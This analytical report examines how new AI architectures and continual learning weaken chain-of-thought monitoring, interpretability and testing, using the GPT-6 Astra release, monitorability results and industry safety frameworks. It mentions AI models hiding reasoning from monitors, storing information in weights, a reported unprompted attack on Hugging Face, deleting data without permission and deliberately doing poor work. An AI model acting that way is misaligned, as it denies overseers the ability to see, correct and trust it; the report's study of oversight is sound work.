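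Sen Sharma and colleagues also edited individual facts in Mamba by making a small change to one set of weights, for instance changing the country Emmanuel Macron is president of to England. The edits usually held when the prompt was reworded and left related facts unchanged. Mamba lacks the feedforward modules where researchers make these edits in a transformer, so the team had to try three other places. Edits worked best in the weights that produce each layer's output.

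One technique transferred only partly. In a transformer, researchers can block the flow of information between two chosen words and see whether the answer changes. Mamba mixes earlier words into a running summary, and Sen Sharma and colleagues could not find a clean way to block one word's influence on a single later word. They could only block its influence on all later words. This still showed roughly how facts moved through the model, but not what the last word of the phrase contributed. A safety team trying to trace where a plan came from would lose important detail.

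Researchers have also begun to look in Mamba for *circuits*, sets of components that together carry out a task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) concerns a standard exercise in which a model must work out who received something in a sentence with two names. Barez and colleagues list this work among the methods that researchers have carried over "with varying success".

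These results are encouraging, especially since the studies of steering and facts appeared within about five months of Mamba. But the models were small, and the researchers were looking for simple facts and behaviours, which are much easier to find than a hidden plan. Even on transformers, nobody has shown that these tools can reliably find one in a leading model.

The results may also depend more on the structure of language than on the design of the network. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that any model that reads text from beginning to end would tend to retrieve facts at the end of a name, because that is the first point at which it can identify whom the sentence is about. If so, the tools should transfer well to other designs that read in order, including looped transformers. There is less reason to expect them to transfer to a diffusion model, which can fill in the end of a sentence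 before the beginning, or to a world model that learns from video.

### Where the tools have more trouble

The evidence from diffusion models is mixed. The logit lens, a simple relative of the tuned lens, worked on the information that DiffusionGemma passes between rounds, but Engels and colleagues struggled to use it on the layers within a round. Many other tools measure a model's behaviour by the next token it predicts, such as "yes" or "no" to a dangerous request. A model that changes dozens of tokens at once lacks such a convenient signal.

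Some latent reasoning models are easier to study than expected. Engels and colleagues cite work on small models in which researchers translated intermediate steps into words and changed the internal numbers, which altered the models' behaviour as predicted. But those models had learned to compress ordinary written reasoning. If a model developed its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning, that reasoning might not resemble text.

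Interpretability can become harder even when a new architecture is still a transformer, as with mixture-of-experts models. When a researcher changes an internal number in one of these models, the routers in later layers may send the token to different experts. If the answer then changes, the researcher can't easily tell whether the number itself or the switch in experts caused it. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can have 256 or more experts, so there are also far more possible circuits to search.

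Many tools also depend on a *proxy*, a simpler network that researchers train to imitate part of the model and then study in its place. A new architecture needs new proxies, and each one might give the same outputs as the original without working the same way. The model could then contain deception even if researchers find no sign of it in the proxy. With an unfamiliar architecture, they would have less experience judging how serious the differences between the proxy and the model were.

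### Testing and training from the outside

Tests of dangerous capabilities should transfer to a new architecture better than any other safety method, because they measure only what a model does. Researchers gave the full-bandwidth transformer and DiffusionGemma the same coding and mathematics tests as ordinary transformers.

But the tests rest on assumptions that a new design could break. Many of them grade written answers, so they would not suit a world model that controls a robot. Testers also need to elicit the most a model can do. If a looped model can make more passes on hard problems, a test with two passes may be a poor guide to what a customer can do with eight. Testers sometimes fine-tune a model on a task to find hidden abilities, but Sheffield and colleagues warn that it might be unclear what fine-tuning means for a very different architecture. Safety frameworks rely on these tests,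 so they have the same weaknesses.

Training for good behaviour is also fairly independent of the network's architecture. A developer can show examples to any model that learns from them, and reward any model whose outputs people can judge. Paulo and colleagues used the same set of conversations to teach Mamba, RWKV and a transformer to chat. The full-bandwidth transformer also went through ordinary instruction tuning. These experiments show that the technique can be used on other networks, but they did not test whether good behaviour holds up equally well in unfamiliar situations, which is the harder question even for transformers.

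Reinforcement learning may need more adjustment. Developers often have to calculate how likely the current version of a model is to write an answer that an earlier version produced. With an ordinary transformer, they can do this from the text alone in one pass. In a full-bandwidth transformer, the probability also depends on internal states that the text does not record. Wang and colleagues propose ways to estimate these states but have not tried them in reinforcement learning.

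The missing states would also affect anyone investigating an incident from a saved transcript, because running the transcript through the model in the ordinary way would not recreate what the model was computing at the time. In a check on four answers, Wang and colleagues found that three passes over the text recovered the states closely enough for the model to predict the same next token 99.88 per cent of the time. This is promising, but the answers averaged only 420 tokens, and an agent may work for days and produce a much longer transcript.

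### Models that keep learning

Continual learning is the hardest case for testing, because a test result applies only to the set of weights that was tested. Today a developer can test a model, release it, and assume that customers are using the same model. If the model keeps learning from its work, it will differ from the tested version from the first day. There is little evidence on this, and most of what follows is reasoning from how current tests work.

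Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of a model that learns separately, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance per month of drifting into dangerous behaviour. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given month is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A perfect test before release would not have prevented this, because the dangerous behaviour develops after release. The developer would have to test the copies repeatedly, and if the tests take two weeks and the copies change every night, the results will be out of date before the tests finish.

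Training for good behaviour has a similar problem. A model that learned to refuse certain requests might gradually stop refusing them if its users rewarded it for being helpful. Probes might also stop working, since researchers fit them to one version of a model's internal numbers. A developer could reduce these risks by updating all copies together, running a short set of tests before each update, and keeping old versions to return to. This would restore some of the separation between training and use, but the model would learn more slowly.

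The timing of the updates also matters for monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues count *test-time training*, in which a model changes its weights many times while working on a single answer, as part of the model's hidden reasoning. They exclude learning between conversations because they see it as a separate process that the company runs. With test-time training, a model could in principle store a result privately in its weights and use it later in the same answer. The most worrying versions train the model in advance to make its own updates as useful as possible, which directly rewards it for storing information in a form nobody can read.

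A safer alternative is to let the model keep written notes. If it writes down in plain English what it has learned and reads the notes before its next task, its weights stay fixed and its opaque depth does not rise. Testers can rerun their tests with the notes included, and a monitor can read the notes. Notes probably can't replace every kind of learning, since people can't acquire most skills just by reading about them. But a developer that used notes where they were good enough would keep far more of its current safety methods than one that changed the weights.

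### The methods compared

In this table, (E) marks a judgement based mainly on experiments and (R) one based on reasoning. Nearly all the experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones.

| Change | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Mechanistic interpretability | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Training for good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformers | Weaker as the number of passes grows (R) | Should mostly work, one pass at a time (R) | Works if testers allow as many passes as users get (R) | Should work (R) |
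| Latent reasoning | Could miss long chains of reasoning (R); a small model wrote less (E) | Some tools work on small models (E) | Ordinary tests work (E) | Instruction tuning works (E); reinforcement learning needs new methods (R) |
| Text diffusion | About as good as for an ordinary model in one case (E) | Works between rounds, with trouble inside them (E) | Ordinary tests work (E) | Should work (R) |
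| State-space models | Somewhat weaker (R) | Most tools tried have worked; blocking single connections has not (E) | Ordinary tests work (E) | Training on conversations works (E) |
| Continual learning | Works if the memory is text; changed weights could hide information (R) | Tools may need refitting as the model changes (R) | Results go out of date (R) | Later learning could undo it (R) |
| World models | Nothing to read unless designers add it (R) | Tools based on the next token don't apply (R) | Needs new tests of actions (R) | Depends more on the goals and limits that designers set (R) |
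| Learning from far less data | Reasoning may be less readable if the model learns less from human writing (R) | Unknown until somebody builds one (R) | Should work if the model stays fixed (R) | Fewer examples might be enough, for good or bad behaviour (R) |

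## Whether a developer will give up an efficient design to keep its models readable

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the closest thing to a test of this question. According to press reports, OpenAI used looping in the model but limited how much. Outsiders still disagree about how much this reduced the model's readability, and about whether OpenAI and its rivals will limit looping next time.

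### The Astra episode

About two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used a looped transformer. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the article and many of the reactions to it. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told The Information that the technique improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. According to the article, this was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra, but people inside and outside OpenAI worried that developers would push the technique much further.

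Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless" (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*). He had in mind an incident in July, when several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside investigators could work out what had happened.

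Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story broke. He wrote that he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Some critics were relieved. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true. He called the clarification "great news", but urged companies to go no further until they had much better tools for aligning and interpreting models.

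Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher, was less reassured. He answered that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. Published models suggest this is possible but not certain. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes one academic model that trained with an average of 32 passes and could still make good use of 64. In another study, performance became unpredictable once a model made more passes than it had in training. Pachocki's reply did not make clear which kind of model Astra is, or whether he was counting depth for each token or across a whole answer. In some looped designs, the depth across a whole answer is far larger.

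### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. To measure monitorability, OpenAI had Astra carry out a task and then asked a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, OpenAI added a hint to the task and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. Some monitors could read only the chain of thought, some could see only Astra's actions and final output, and some could see everything.

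Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When Astra reasoned at length, most of the gap disappeared, though it remained in two of the tests. Monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but those given everything generally did worse.

OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over how it writes its reasoning, but this denial covers only that control. Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, went further and said that the whole drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence. Mowshowitz doubts this, because the drop was much larger than past trends would predict and happened in the same model as a change of architecture. OpenAI could test Korbak's claim by training two smaller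 models that differ only in whether they loop, and publishing how readable each one is.

If OpenAI is right, refusing looped designs would not save chain-of-thought monitoring. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons, none of them looping. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better initial training lets them do more without writing anything down. A developer could give up an efficient design to keep its models readable and still lose most of that readability a year or two later.

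### How much Astra can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured this last ability directly by giving Astra competition mathematics problems and requiring an answer with no written reasoning. The result is a *time horizon*, which is how long people need to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

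A second group of outside researchers tested Astra on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, puzzles and code. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they concluded that Astra's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. They had previously predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Their estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of their 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard problems to find the limit of its ability. The usual calculation, on the 31 benchmarks with short answers, gave 150 minutes. The researchers thought this was far too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When they calculated a time horizon for each benchmark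 where this was possible, the median was 2 to 3 minutes.

The raw scores are stronger evidence. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra solved 77 per cent of the competition mathematics problems, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a set of abstract visual puzzles, Astra scored 92 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 28 per cent. The researchers gave Astra a different prompt, which helped it answer immediately, but they don't think this changed the results much.

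Neither test shows that Astra can plan something harmful without writing it down. The institute did not test whether Astra could get past a monitor, and it made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall. It also warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the result.

The tests don't show what caused the jump, either, but a small change in depth could be enough. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open-weight models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the time horizon. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes 3.1 doublings, so by that rule, a model about 2.3 times as deep as Sol (1.3^3.1) would account for the whole improvement. According to the post, the 1.3 figure is uncertain and repeated passes would probably help less than new layers. OpenAI has also not said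 how deep Sol is. Still, the calculation makes "within a factor of two" less reassuring than it first appears.

### Would a larger model hide as much?

Raschka thinks the alarm was misplaced and calls looping "a tiny architectural tweak". A looped model can still write out its reasoning. Looping adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, so the model may need to write fewer intermediate steps. A larger model may also need fewer steps, yet nobody raised an alarm about the difference between OpenAI's small model, Luna, and the larger Sol.

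He is right about models of equal depth. A model that runs 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once, and may be slightly easier, because repeating the same weights limits what the model can compute.

Developers may be able to increase hidden computation more easily in a looped model than in an ordinary transformer. An ordinary transformer needs all its layers from the start of training, so doubling the depth makes the whole run slower and more expensive. This has discouraged developers from building very deep models. A looped model can do most of its training with a few passes and learn to use more near the end. If that works well in large models, a developer could multiply the hidden computation at little extra cost. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he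 thought a slide towards a large number of loops would be very bad.

### What a developer gives up by refusing

The published results on looped transformers point to large savings in memory and much smaller savings in computing. Kahn reports a larger computing saving, with looped transformers matching standard ones on 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. If that were true, no company could refuse them for long.

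ByteDance's Ouro shows how easily people can confuse savings in memory with savings in computation. According to the paper that introduced it, a version with 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. It has 78 per cent fewer weights to store than a 12-billion-parameter model. But Ouro runs its layers four times, so each token takes about as much computation as in an ordinary model with 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 billion parameters. That is about 13 per cent less computation than a 12-billion-parameter model needs.

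| Looped model | Compared with | Weights to store | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, two passes | The same layers run once | The same | Almost double |
| Ouro, four passes | An ordinary model with 12 billion parameters | 78% fewer | About 13% less per token |
| SMELT | An ordinary model of about the same size and running cost | About the same | 7 to 18% less in training |

SMELT gives the fairest estimate of what a developer gives up by not looping, because it held the other costs roughly equal. On a training run as large as the $9.5 billion one priced earlier, a developer that refused to loop would pay $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion more for the same quality.

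The loss looks smaller when measured in time. The computing behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it takes 16 days to make up for giving up a 7 per cent saving and 45 days for an 18 per cent saving. A leader could tolerate a delay of two to six weeks. The savings estimates come from models far smaller than Astra, though, and the gain may grow with scale, as the transformer's did.

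Looping also makes large models easier to fit on chips. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a second-hand estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. On that estimate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the ordinary model needs 125 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, and the looped model needs 91. But if all its layers ran twice, the looped model would do 45 per cent more arithmetic per token. The trade therefore makes more sense for a developer short of memory than for one short of computing power.

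Refusing an efficient design would cost a developer far more if a deeper version let models stop writing most of their reasoning. If OpenAI still uses half its computing to serve customers, it is spending about $25 billion on that this year. A design that produced equally good answers with half as many tokens, at the same cost per token, could save up to $12.5 billion a year. Nobody has published evidence of such a saving in a frontier model. The mild form of looping that OpenAI reportedly used is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would do if refusing cost ten times as much.

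### What rivals do to the decision

A developer also has to consider what its competitors will do. Suppose two companies sell similar models, and a more opaque design would let either of them take 5 in profit from the other. A company that switched would also lose 3, because it would miss failures it used to catch. If only one switches, it gains 2 and its rival loses 5. If both switch, neither takes any business from the other and each loses 3. Whatever the other does, each company does better by switching, so both switch and end up worse off than if neither had.

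If each company valued readability at 6 instead of 3, neither would have a reason to switch, even if the other did. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects companies to value oversight more. He thinks monitorability will soon become a major bottleneck for responsible developers, because a given flaw in a model does more damage as the model becomes more capable. Mowshowitz replies that a readable chain of thought also protects the public, and that companies will give up too much readability because they don't bear the whole loss.

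The leading developers' safety frameworks show how they have planned for competitors who take fewer precautions. All three have included a provision for this.

| Developer and revision | Provision for less careful rivals |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024, kept through 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
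| Google DeepMind, February 2025, kept in September 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, judge that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. |
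| Anthropic, February 2026 | It separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped its earlier commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. |

The 2026 revision loosened the policy the most. The earlier policy required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, unless it used the exception for rivals. In the revision, Anthropic said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company in a close race could therefore continue even if it saw a serious risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

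Some of the revisions have tightened the rules. In 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks and extended its safety reviews to large deployments inside the company. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion, a related danger, from its list. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind also proposed using an automated monitor to read a model's written reasoning as an early safeguard against deception. A design that made this reasoning unreadable would remove a safeguard the framework relies on.

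None of the provisions about rivals mentions network architecture, and their rationale applies poorly to it. If a competitor's model will already help anyone build a weapon, one more company's refusal may prevent little harm. But a company reads its model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing on the company's own computers and for its own customers, and it needs to know this just as much if a rival stops reading its models' reasoning. A developer that cited its competitors as a reason to adopt an opaque design would be making a commercial argument.

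### Does staying in front wear away the focus on safety?

Critics of the leading developers think they will yield to commercial pressure anyway. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote that OpenAI had decided to stay competitive by "burning down the only meaningful bit of safety assurance" available. On this view, a company first seeks to be at the frontier for safety reasons, then treats whatever keeps it there as necessary. It gives up its precautions one at a time because dropping each one seems less dangerous than letting a less careful company take the lead.

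Pachocki comes close to describing this pressure. He writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, though he adds that greatly speeding up such research is not necessarily the right thing for researchers collectively. His strongest argument for continuing quickly is that society will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers reach them. But he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to. He also says that no laboratory can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

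OpenAI replies that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, Sol, and that good behaviour matters more than monitoring. It replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks in a simulation and used a monitor to check for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

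The fall from 73 flags to 34 could mean that Astra misbehaves less often or that the monitor misses more, because OpenAI's usual monitor reads the chain of thought along with the model's actions, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less. Most of the examples OpenAI gives are visible actions, which monitors catch at least as well in Astra as in Sol, so part of the fall probably reflects less misbehavior. OpenAI accepts that monitoring actions alone may not be enough to catch subtler problems, such as a model deliberately doing poor work.

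The criticism is strongest as a prediction of what OpenAI will do. OpenAI limited the looping, according to Pachocki, and it published unflattering results about its own model. A company that had stopped caring about readability would have had little reason to do either. But OpenAI also released a model that it knew was harder to monitor, and the Astra episode doesn't show what it would do if a rival gained a large advantage from an opaque design.

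Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had this problem. According to Mowshowitz, it disclosed that it had accidentally applied training pressure to its models' chains of thought. Such pressure saves no money, and it can make reasoning less trustworthy even in an ordinary transformer.

### Advice from the industry

The leading developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had already advised them on this. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in January 2026, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability can provide similar insight.

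The "all else equal" qualification removes most of the recommendation's force, because developers are tempted by opaque designs that are cheaper or more capable. The brief would still help a company choose between two designs that perform about equally well. OpenAI could also argue that Astra complies, since the model still has to write out its reasoning on hard enough problems. The brief doesn't recommend publishing internal chains of thought, because developers might then feel pressure to tidy them up for readers.

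### Reporting what a design allows

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which appeared a week after Astra's release, would leave the choice of design to the company but make it visible. Companies would do three things:

- They would regularly report how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, with opaque serial depth as the suggested measure, and have an outside body verify the figures.
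- They would share their evidence on monitorability about every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results so that they could check them and run their own tests.
- They would publish a policy that explains which designs they consider risky, what tests would show that such a design was acceptable, and how they weigh performance against readability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that the company never releases. Including prototypes matters because a company loses much less if it drops a design early than if it has already built a product on it. Redwood also wants companies to report roughly how much of their research effort goes into such designs.

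Pachocki's remark about GPT-4 was a small step towards such a report, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot turn "a factor of two" into a number. Redwood suggests that companies compare their models with an open-weight model, whose depth anyone can calculate. A fuller report would also cover OpenAI's unreleased models, not only Astra, and an outside body would confirm the figure.

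Redwood Research concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property. During the Astra episode, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised the related objection that publishing technical methods helps other developers build equally powerful models. Redwood's scheme reduces this problem because the verifier would not need to see the design. The verifier could instead interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. A rival would also learn much less from a single depth figure than from a description of the network, although a sudden doubling would still suggest that looping or a similar technique was worth trying.

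Depth is an incomplete measure, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend using it alongside tests of monitorability, although there is no agreement on which tasks those tests should use. Redwood offers another measure that would have been useful for Astra. A company would measure how much a new method improves a model's performance overall, and how much it improves performance without written reasoning. If performance without written reasoning improved much faster than overall performance, the method would deserve a closer look, whatever its depth.

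### A shared limit

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, wants the industry to agree on a standard. He urged Pachocki to lead the effort and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Several people at OpenAI publicly agreed. Jasmine Wang, then at the company, called for several laboratories to commit to avoiding models that reason mainly in their internal numbers. Korbak hoped laboratories would jointly promise never to train such a model at the frontier.

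A shared limit addresses the problem in the two-company example if each company can check that the other has not switched. Neither then loses business by keeping its models readable, and each keeps the 3 it would otherwise have lost. This only works if every serious competitor joins. A Chinese developer of open-weight models, or a start-up whose whole plan depends on latent reasoning, might see the limit as a chance to catch up. Competitors who agree to restrict their products may also face problems under competition law, so Mowshowitz suggests that each make its own public commitment instead.

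Achiam thinks that chain-of-thought monitoring was always too fragile to rely on for long-term safety, and that coordinating an industry around it would be a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, especially when there is no long-term replacement. Shavit has the better argument about the next year or two, but Achiam's point is a good reason for a standard not to prescribe a monitoring method, so that interpretability could eventually take over. Greenblatt doubts that interpretability will work well enough within a year.

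No leading developer appears to have adopted Redwood's scheme or agreed to a shared limit. OpenAI has come closest. It promised to report in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, how far its models can control what they write in their reasoning, and it did so for Astra. It also said it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. But the system card does not define the limit, so outsiders could not tell if OpenAI had crossed it.

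AI developers publish incomplete information about how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that they publish four indicators: how natural a model's written reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well a monitor detects problems, and how much it helps to read the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four. In Europe, Constantin notes, a code of practice already asks for some of this information in filings to the EU's AI Office.

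## Whether entrants take up safety practices and whether the law reaches them

Anthropic was once an entrant. Former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021, partly because of disagreements over safety, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. Two years later it published the first safety framework. So a new company can bring safety norms from an older one and even add to them. It is less clear that the entrants of 2026 will do the same. The laws that might compel them apply mostly according to how much computing power a company uses and how much money it makes, and a start-up with an efficient method might have little of either.

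### Where the entrants come from

Most of the new companies have founders who worked at a leading developer. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the following month. Mira Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, left that September and announced Thinking Machines in 2025. Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, co-led a research team at Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Harsh Mehta, built the first version of Anthropic's internal research platform. Mirendil launched with a team of 20 from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026).

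In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with several colleagues. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in the company, which plans to automate research, beginning with machine learning. The excerpts from Dean's announcement in Jacobs and Dean's *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* do not mention safety. This is weak evidence about the company's safety practices, because the excerpts are short and mostly cover its mission, investors and hiring.

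In the next table, "not checked" means the company may or may not have a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) checked DeepSeek and found no published framework, though the company could still have internal rules.

| Company | Started | Where founders worked before | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | None found, June 2026 |
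| Reflection AI | 2024 | Google DeepMind | Not checked |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI | Not checked |
| Thinking Machines | Announced 2025 | OpenAI | A statement on releasing models, with a fuller framework promised |
| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | Not checked | Not checked |
| AMI Labs | January 2026 | Meta | Not checked |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Not checked |
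| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Google | Not checked |

### How long the first frameworks took

Even if the youngest companies have published nothing, they are not yet late compared with earlier developers. The next table shows how long five developers took to publish a first framework. Deciding which model was each developer's first frontier model requires judgement, and the starting date for Meta is that of its AI laboratory.

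| Developer | Founded | First frontier model | First framework | Time from founding | Time from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | September 2023 | About 2½ years | 6 months |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | GPT-3, June 2020 | December 2023 | 8 years | 3½ years |
| Google DeepMind | April 2023, by merger | PaLM, April 2022 | May 2024 | 13 months | 25 months |
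| Meta | December 2013 | Llama, February 2023 | February 2025 | 11 years | 2 years |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok, November 2023 | February 2025, as a draft | 23 months | 15 months |

These intervals make the older companies look slower than they were, because nobody had published a framework before September 2023. Counting from that date, OpenAI took three months to publish one, Google DeepMind took eight, and Meta and xAI each took 17. By March 2025 there were twelve frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

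An entrant today has much less work to do because it can start from a published template. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is meant for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. It starts with cheap preliminary tests and adds stricter measures as the models improve. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the European code of practice, and anyone may copy it freely. A company with a billion dollars could adapt one of these in weeks, so if it releases a frontier model without a framework, cost will not be the reason.

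### What Thinking Machines did before a release

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company decided to release Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models that anyone can download. Its staff first tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it. They also tried harmful prompts in 17 languages, using text, images and sound, alongside harmless prompts that looked similar.

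Four outside organisations then tested the models before release. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, FAR.AI tested whether the models would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Scale AI checked whether they broke the company's written rules for them. Handshake AI tested how the models treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. Finally, the company fine-tuned copies of both models to obey harmful requests, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. The altered copies were about as dangerous as other open-weight models.

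Much of this resembles what the leading developers do, and Thinking Machines also has a safety team. It promises a more detailed framework that will cover tests, access and the conditions for stopping a release. All the tests measure the models' behaviour, so they should transfer fairly well to a new architecture. The post does not discuss monitoring the models' chains of thought.

Thinking Machines' standard for release is less reassuring than its tests. The company asked whether its models would add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available. Under that standard, if a careless rival released a more dangerous open-weight model, Thinking Machines could release one just as dangerous. The company acknowledges that it will have to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

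### When staff move and the norms do not

Other companies drew people from the same laboratories but adopted far fewer safety practices. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI with researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. It also found that xAI's framework did not tie release decisions to whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Mistral, whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, ranked last of the nine companies in the index.

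Founders' views probably affect a new company's safety practices more than their previous employers do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, whereas the index describes Mistral's leaders as consistently playing down frontier risk. A company whose founders left to pursue a technical idea might or might not adopt safety practices. Staff can bring safety norms to a new company, but they do so reliably only when its leaders want them.

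### Ratings, pledges and customers

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, no company scored above a B-.

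These grades support the claim that the norms weaken outside the three companies that developed them. But the grades are expert judgements, and they depend partly on whether companies publish documents. The reviewers found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, but they attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment. A company there might follow government rules without writing its own. The index does not rate the newest research companies, such as AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes.

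Public pledges have had a better record, but with clear gaps. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and METR reports that four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among the original sixteen, but two years after the summit the index still listed a full framework among the things each needed to publish.

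A published framework may also commit a company to little. New laws increasingly rely on these documents, so *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from older hazardous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The index's reviewers found that some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The leading companies have loosened their promises to pause, so an entrant that copies them today adopts a weaker norm than it would have in 2024.

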